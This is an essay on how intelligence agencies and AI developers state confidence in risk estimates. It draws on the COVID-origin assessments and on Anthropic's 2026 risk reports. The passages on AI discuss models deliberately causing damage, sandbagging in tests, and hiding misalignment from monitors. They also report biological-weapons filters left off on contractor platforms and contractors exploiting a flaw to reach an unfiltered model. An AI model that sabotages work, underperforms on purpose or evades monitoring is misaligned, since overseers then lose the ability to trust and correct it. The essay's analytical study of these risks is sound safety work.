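President Bush faced the opposite situation in 2007, when American intelligence agencies found that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalls telling Bush that it was "of course" part of a weapons programme. But his staff could find no other parts of such a programme, so he could report this only with low confidence. Bush decided not to attack, because his policy required an imminent threat. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, so the United States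 had time to keep watching. These accounts come largely from the memoirs of Hayden and Morell, who had reason to present their advice as careful.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also ran an experiment with 223 officials at the National War College in Washington. Each official read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a threat to air travel. In the hostage case, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain building at either 60% or 75%. The researchers also varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much they disagreed, and whether they expected further work to change their estimate. All of this information affected the officials' judgements. The information about further work had its largest effect on whether officials wanted to wait.

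On a seven-point scale, support for delay averaged about 5.3 when further work could change the estimate and the analysts disagreed, and 5.2 when they largely agreed. When further work was unlikely to change the estimate, support fell to 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and to 4.3 if they didn't. So officials favored delay when the analysts disagreed, even if more work was unlikely to change the estimate. They may have hoped that the analysts would settle their differences by talking, or they may just have felt uneasy.

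In a second study, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed by at least three points a quarter of the time. If untrained people can distinguish the three kinds, professional analysts presumably can too. But the officials in the first experiment read short explanations, so the results support explaining confidence much more than they support the one-word ratings that agencies use, such as "low" or "moderate".

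The National Intelligence University's paper calls it "nonsensical" to write that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then report low confidence. Hayden's briefing suggests that this goes too far. A doctor can also be nearly certain that a patient doesn't have a rare disease without having run a single test, simply because hardly anybody has it. Still, the paper has a point if low confidence means that the estimate could easily move. An honest estimate today must equal the average of what the analyst expects to think later. If an analyst is 95% sure of an invasion and the next report might cut this to 50%, the chance of such a report can't be more than one in ten, because even if every other report brought certainty,

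0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 100% = 95%.

An analyst whose estimate is 60% could expect the next report to move it to either 20% or 100%, with equal chances. A near-certain estimate can lack direct evidence, but it can't also be very likely to change by much.

### Ninety days on the origins of COVID-19

In May 2021, President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to review whether the pandemic had begun with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. ODNI (2021) announced on 27 August that they had finished their review.

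U.S. intelligence agencies did not agree on the origin of COVID-19. According to the summary ODNI released, every agency considered both natural exposure to an animal and a laboratory accident plausible. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought natural exposure was most likely, with low confidence. The FBI thought a laboratory accident was most likely, with moderate confidence. Analysts at three other agencies could not settle on either explanation. The agencies agreed on some narrower points, including that Chinese officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak began.

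The agencies also said they didn't expect to do better without new information, such as samples from the earliest patients, and that they would probably need China's cooperation to get it. Biden could tell from this that another 90 days of analysis would achieve little and that pressing China for data would be more useful.

Their wording was not as good. Four agencies and the council assessed "with low confidence" that the first infection was "most likely" natural. This wording seems to do what Directive 203 had forbidden six years earlier. It also gave no numerical probability, so "most likely" could have meant 51% or 85%, and readers who knew only that confidence was low might have guessed that the probability was low too.

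In a May 2020 report for the government, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory placed "equal weight" on three possible origins of the COVID-19 virus: natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a modified one. If they meant equal probability, they thought there was a two-thirds chance that the virus had come from a laboratory, which is easy to miss because the phrase sounds neutral. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* described the report after ODNI released it in June 2026.

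New intelligence led the Department of Energy, which had been undecided, to favour a laboratory origin for COVID-19 with low confidence in 2023, according to ProPublica. The CIA remained undecided until January 2025, when it reached the same conclusion, also with low confidence. It had no new intelligence and based its view on a reanalysis of existing material, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*.

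KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* reported that the CIA's director, William Burns, had asked for a clear determination of COVID-19's origin in the last weeks of the Biden administration. A news story quoted by the blog Isegoria (2025) said he was agnostic about which theory his analysts chose. If so, he wanted what Kruglanski calls nonspecific closure, meaning a definite answer, whichever it was. The low confidence rating let analysts give him one without pretending that the evidence had improved. An analyst who leans 55% towards one theory does no harm by admitting it, but people outside the CIA could easily have thought that the evidence had changed, rather than the director's request.

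An inconclusive finding can also serve someone's interests. In May 2026 James Erdman, a CIA officer who had investigated the origins of COVID-19 for ODNI, testified to a Senate committee. According to Rev's *COVID-19 Whistleblower Hearing*, he said the CIA was considering a finding of a laboratory leak on 12 August 2021, less than two weeks before the deadline, but had changed course by 17 August. He said he did not know why, because the CIA had not given him the documents. He also alleged that managers rewrote a later analysis overnight so that it reached no conclusion. A CIA spokesperson called the testimony "dishonest political theater".

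The records ODNI released in June do not settle the dispute. U.S. Right to Know, which has long pressed for such documents, thought they showed analysts weighing competing theories rather than trying to confirm a settled conclusion. If Erdman is right, managers used uncertainty to avoid an unwelcome answer. But a change in the last days before a deadline could also mean that someone found a flaw in the argument.

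### How the press reported low confidence

CBS News put "low confidence" in its headline about the CIA's new view of Covid's origin. KSL left it out of the headline but included it in the summary at the top of the story. The Daily Mail's headline was "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* rated this misleading because the agency still thought both a lab origin and a natural origin were plausible. A confidence rating is easily lost in a headline, though three examples are too few to tell how often this happens.

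Politicians can drop confidence ratings too. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the CIA's finding that a laboratory leak was the most plausible explanation and said that the most important thing now was to "make China pay". Friedman and Zeckhauser note that many people think a government should have solid evidence, not just a favoured theory, before it deliberately harms anyone. On that view, the low confidence rating was the part of the CIA's statement that mattered most for Cotton's proposal.

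### Objections to ratings

Confidence ratings can protect the analyst more than they inform the reader. An analyst who attaches "low confidence" to an estimate has an excuse if it turns out wrong. "Moderate" is safer still, because it expresses doubt without making the estimate sound useless. The National Intelligence University's paper found that most products appeared to default to "moderate".

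An agency could discourage this by recording how far each estimate moves over the following year and comparing that with its confidence rating. It can already check probabilities by seeing whether events its analysts call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Estimates rated "low" should move more than those rated "high" when new evidence arrives, as the first analyst's did in the port example. If they don't, the ratings don't show how firm the estimates are. This test works only where agencies keep collecting evidence, because even a poorly founded estimate won't change if nobody learns anything new.

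Busy people may also ignore the ratings, or never see them. A former intelligence official who wrote and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used Directive 203's framework. He found it cumbersome, and thought analysts often did their best work in a quick email or telephone call. But an analyst on the telephone can still say "about 60%", which takes less time than arguing over whether something is "likely" or "very likely". The officials at the National War College did respond to confidence information when the researchers put it in plain sentences beside the estimate.

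The British government expresses probabilities in words to avoid false precision. Most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% might look more exact than it is. Critics of the American system say its confidence levels also suggest false precision, because they use statistical language without statistical calculations. But in 2018 Friedman and four colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and found that rounding them into seven categories like those of Directive 203 made them less accurate. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, so at least some people can make finer distinctions than the official scales allow.

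Analysts could avoid much of the false precision by saying what evidence would change their estimate. The analyst with 10 observations might report a 60% chance that the smugglers will use the port and add that five shipments elsewhere would lower it to 40%. The customs chief would then know how much to trust the estimate and when to ask for a new one.

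## Stating confidence in AI risk reports

AI companies have no shared probability scale like those intelligence agencies use. Anthropic sums up each catastrophic risk it assesses in a word or two. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The company again rated misalignment risk "very low" in February 2026, then changed the rating to "low" in August, and it is hard to tell which of its views had changed.

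### From "very low" to "low"

The rating concerns models that deliberately cause damage on their own, for example by altering the results of safety research. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised it to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. But the company thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and said it chose the higher rating to reflect greater uncertainty.

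Readers learned from Claude Mythos 5's review of the draft that senior staff had argued on both sides. The review also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and said it would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. The publication date therefore limited how fully the company explained its doubts.

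Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a very small probability. If an assessor's best guess is 0.1%, the true figure could be several percentage points higher, but it can't be more than a tenth of a point lower, so greater uncertainty usually raises the average of the possible values. Anthropic may have reasoned this way. Or it may have kept the same probability and added a safety margin, or meant only that it was less sure than before. An executive deciding whether to pay for another safeguard would want to know which of these it meant.

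Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic handled similar doubts by stating its confidence separately from its risk rating. It rated the risk from automated research "low" and added that it was less confident of this than before, as Mowshowitz notes. The misalignment section uses one word for both, so a reader can't separate the size of the risk from the company's confidence in its estimate.

Readers also don't know how large a risk each word covers. Anthropic included a section that defines misalignment and explains when it counts as severe, widespread or already known. But Mowshowitz doesn't think there is a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". He would have been inclined to call the risk "medium". Without a scale, readers can't tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the size of the risk or only about what the word means.

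He also found a problem with the claim that the arguments still supported "very low". Anthropic had separately given a rating of "low" to the risk that somebody would deliberately train a harmful model. The total risk from misalignment can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating could not have been lower than "low".

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic also changed a rating it had already published. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons questions did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where around 133 million exchanges took place. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that could have revealed the gap.

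Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 somebody who wanted to build a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. When it discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk.

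Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating for one category from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which a blogger interprets the report for security specialists, identifies the category as known chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It wrote that finding this gap suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

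It already knew of one more. In April 2026, an outside tip had led it to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which was accessible this way without the biological filters for about two weeks.

The search for misuse was fairly reassuring, but the gap showed that Anthropic had known less about its own systems than it thought. With a separate confidence rating, the company could have kept "very low" for February and added that it now had much less confidence in that judgement. Changing the rating was still better than leaving it alone, because readers can now see how well the company's first attempt held up. They should also expect that Anthropic missed something in the August report, as it more or less admitted.

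### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

On 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the August report's section on misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models.

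They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their doubt about detection matters a great deal, because a finding of "low" is only informative if the assessors would probably have found something else when the risk was high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is really high. Assessors with weak methods conclude "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After they report "low", the chance that the risk is high is

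(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

A long report would have moved a sensible reader by only two percentage points.

Mowshowitz was slightly less confident after reading the report. He reasoned that Anthropic would have presented the best arguments it could find, and he had expected them to be stronger. This is a fair inference about a company that wants to reassure people, though it would be less fair if Anthropic had left out its best evidence to protect trade secrets.

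METR scores a company's risk assessment separately on whether the company provided enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous, and whether METR agrees with the conclusion. Its March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026), already had separate headings for information and rigour. Separate scores stop readers from mistaking agreement with the conclusion for praise of the assessment, since a company can reach the right answer by a bad argument. METR thought Anthropic had done this in February, when it rated the risk from automated research "very low" (METR, 2026).

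The scores also suggest different remedies. If the information was poor, the company should give reviewers more access. If the analysis was poor, more access won't help much, and somebody needs to rewrite the argument or run better tests. If METR simply disagrees with the conclusion, the two sides can look for the evidence they interpret differently. A single overall mark wouldn't distinguish these cases, just as "low" doesn't distinguish a small risk from an uncertain one.

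METR's reason for agreeing will also go out of date faster than Anthropic's reasons might. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well, the next model may be safe for the same reason, but the argument that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm gets weaker with every improvement. METR's review came out 97 days after the 15 July cut-off for Anthropic's rating, and by then Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.

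### Adding up the doubts in a safety case

An overall rating should depend on how well each part of the argument holds up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work this out for an argument that an AI system is too weak to be dangerous in cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how far to trust them.

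The main claim in the example is that releasing the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". That claim depends on two narrower ones. One is that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these rests on further claims and on test results.

Assessors record every doubt they can find about each part of the argument, such as a test that may have been too easy. They then try to remove the doubts by changing the system or the argument. Because there are usually too many doubts to investigate at once, Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how likely each is to be justified, how badly it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to settle. They also want outsiders to take part, with the explicit goal of finding flaws.

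Assessors can then estimate how likely each remaining part is to be true, and combine the estimates in one of two ways. They can multiply the probabilities together, or they can add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%. Barrett and colleagues tried both on a small fragment of a safety case with seven parts. To be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in every part. Multiplying gives

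0.993⁷ ≈ 95.2%,

and adding the doubts gives

100% − (7 × 0.7%) = 95.1%.

If confidence in each of the seven parts were 95%, overall confidence would be about 70% if the confidence levels are multiplied, or 65% if the chances of error are added and subtracted from 100%. Barrett and colleagues think it would be very hard to reach 99.3% confidence in each part, especially for judgements about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts.

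The strength of the main claim matters as much as the confidence in it. A developer could claim that a system poses no cyber risk but be only fairly confident. Or it could make the weaker claim that there is at most a 2% chance of damage above a certain amount, and be more confident of that. So two companies could both report 95% confidence while describing very different amounts of danger.

### Assumptions that several steps share

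Multiplication gives the right answer only if the parts are independent, and in practice they often rest on the same assumption. Suppose that all seven parts of the argument assume that the model did its best in the tests. If it did, each part is 99.3% likely to be true. But there is a 10% chance that the model deliberately held back, in which case the whole argument fails. The real chance that the main claim is properly supported is

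0.9 × 95.2% ≈ 86%.

An assessor who assumes the model tried its best will report 95%. A more careful colleague might allow for the chance that it didn't at every step, and lower each of the seven estimates to about 89%. Multiplying those gives about 46%, which counts the same doubt seven times. The solution is to write down the shared assumption, estimate its probability once, and judge the other parts as if it holds.

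Barrett and colleagues warn that their figures assume a claim has independent parts that must all be true. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might give better results. Anthropic used four such arguments to conclude that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, widespread misalignment that was still unknown. The arguments drew on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic judged such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of the arguments and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

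Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, and each argument halves them. The odds fall to 1 to 64, or a chance of about 1.5%. But if all four depend on the same assumption and the last three add nothing to the first, the odds halve only once, to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

Anthropic's grounds are probably somewhere in between. Much of its evidence is that it has not seen severe misalignment, which depends on the models being unable to hide it well. Anthropic's first claim was that they can't, and it rated strong covert abilities "unlikely". According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

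Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to another step. Anthropic thought it "somewhat likely" that it could prevent or limit the harm from hidden, widespread misalignment. But such misalignment could exist only if everybody had already missed it, so Anthropic should have estimated its chances of containing the harm on the assumption that it had already been badly wrong. He thinks a company in that position would probably not have contained it.

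### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed a more general form of this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Physicists had argued that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. Ord and his colleagues pointed out that when an argument implies a tiny risk, the chance that the argument contains a mistake can be much larger than that risk.

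If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the total chance of disaster is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

P(X | A) is the risk that the argument implies if it is sound, and P(X | not A) is the risk if it isn't. Suppose a safety argument is 90% likely to be sound and implies a risk of 0.1%. If it is unsound, the risk is 5%. The total is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

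which is nearly six times the 0.1% that the company would have put in its summary.

Most of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. If the company improved the system until its argument implied a risk of only 0.01%, the total would fall only to about 0.51%, unless the improvements also reduced the risk in cases where the argument was wrong. If the company instead checked the argument until it was 95% likely to be sound, the total would fall to about 0.35%. Past a certain point, then, a company gains more from an outside reviewer who looks for errors than from another reassuring test of the same kind.

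All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often AI companies' safety arguments are sound. Anthropic's February report provides a crude check. Within six months, the company found that it had left the contractor platforms out of its argument about biological weapons, and METR found that another section did not adequately support its conclusion. One report is far too small a sample to establish a rate, but it suggests that 90% may be too high.

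But a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Anthropic's correction moved the biological rating only from "very low" to "low". METR's belief that the July models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe is also a reason to think the risk was small even if Anthropic's own argument failed. If this lowered the 5% in the example to 1%, the total would be 0.19%. A second, independent reason can therefore help more than a lot of work on the first.

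### Reporting that experts disagree

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, describes a range of expert views on the risk that people lose control of AI instead of giving a single rating. Some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest chance of happening but deserves attention because the harm could be so great.

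Reporting that experts disagree is more honest than using a compromise word that few of them would have chosen, but the result is hard to act on. A minister learns that the question is open, but not how many experts hold each view, what probabilities they have in mind, or what evidence divides them. An AI company couldn't base a release process on this, because it has to decide whether to go ahead.

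A company could still report disagreement among its own assessors alongside a rating. Suppose five assessors separately put a risk at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 2% and 10%. The middle estimate is 0.2%, while the average is about 2.5%. The company might fairly call the risk "very low" or "low", depending on which figure it used. Executives would learn more from seeing that one assessor's estimate was 100 times as high as two of the others than from either label.

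Anthropic's senior staff disagreed about the misalignment rating in August, but the company published the rating as a single word. If it had included the range of their estimates, readers would have understood much better what the change to "low" meant.

### Would the numbers be invented?

The research on intelligence estimates found that people understand numerical probabilities better than words, so the simplest improvement would be for AI companies to publish numbers. The obvious objection is that the companies would have to make the numbers up.

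The lack of standards that Cotra complains of strengthens this objection. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she points out that it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She also thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

Engineers in older industries can rely on standards, such as those for car electronics and aircraft software, that specify how thorough the safety work must be for a given level of risk. Each AI developer has to decide for itself how much work is enough.

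Barrett and colleagues also found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but they thought trying could improve a safety case, because people would have to examine each doubt in turn. To make the numbers less subjective, they tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them over several rounds. They used language models in place of the experts. This procedure has an advantage over asking a few employees, because other people can repeat it and inspect the models' reasoning. But repeating it won't reveal an error that all the models share, and language models that learned from similar text may well share some.

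Anthropic has already published numbers for one danger, a catastrophe from new kinds of biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that each well-resourced group would try to develop one at between 1% and 10%. It gave each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and put the chance that somebody would then use or accidentally release the weapon at between 5% and 20% per decade. It concluded that the overall chance was at most about 1 in 50 per decade, and cited figures as low as 1 in 20,000. Both ends of that range match the arithmetic if there are ten such groups:

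10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, or 1 in 50,

and

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

The high estimate is 400 times the low one, so the risk is very uncertain. But the numbers let Mowshowitz say exactly where he disagreed. He thinks the estimated chance of use or accidental release is far too low, given how often people have accidentally released dangerous germs. He also thinks groups would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed. This is another case where the steps aren't independent. If AI doubles the chance of success and that doubles the number of attempts, the overall risk quadruples.

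Nobody could have disputed the word "unlikely" in that much detail, which is probably the best reason to publish rough numbers even when they are partly guesses. Companies can avoid much of the false precision by giving a wide range and explaining the basis for each figure. If an assessor has so little evidence that they can only narrow the risk to between almost zero and 30%, they should tell the executives that too, because it means the assessment hasn't ruled out much.

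Like intelligence analysts, AI companies could also say what evidence would change a rating, and add a date by which they expect to have it. METR's explanation of why the risk was low suggests how this could work. In August, Anthropic might have estimated a 0.1% to 2% chance that its current models would contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment over the following year, and said it was relying mainly on the models' limited ability to carry out long plans unnoticed. It could have promised to reconsider if a model carried out such a plan unnoticed in a test, or if it trained a much more capable model, and in any case by the middle of November.

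Anyone could then have checked in November whether the company had reviewed its rating. If it hadn't, readers would have known to stop relying on the rating, even if nobody had yet found anything wrong with it.
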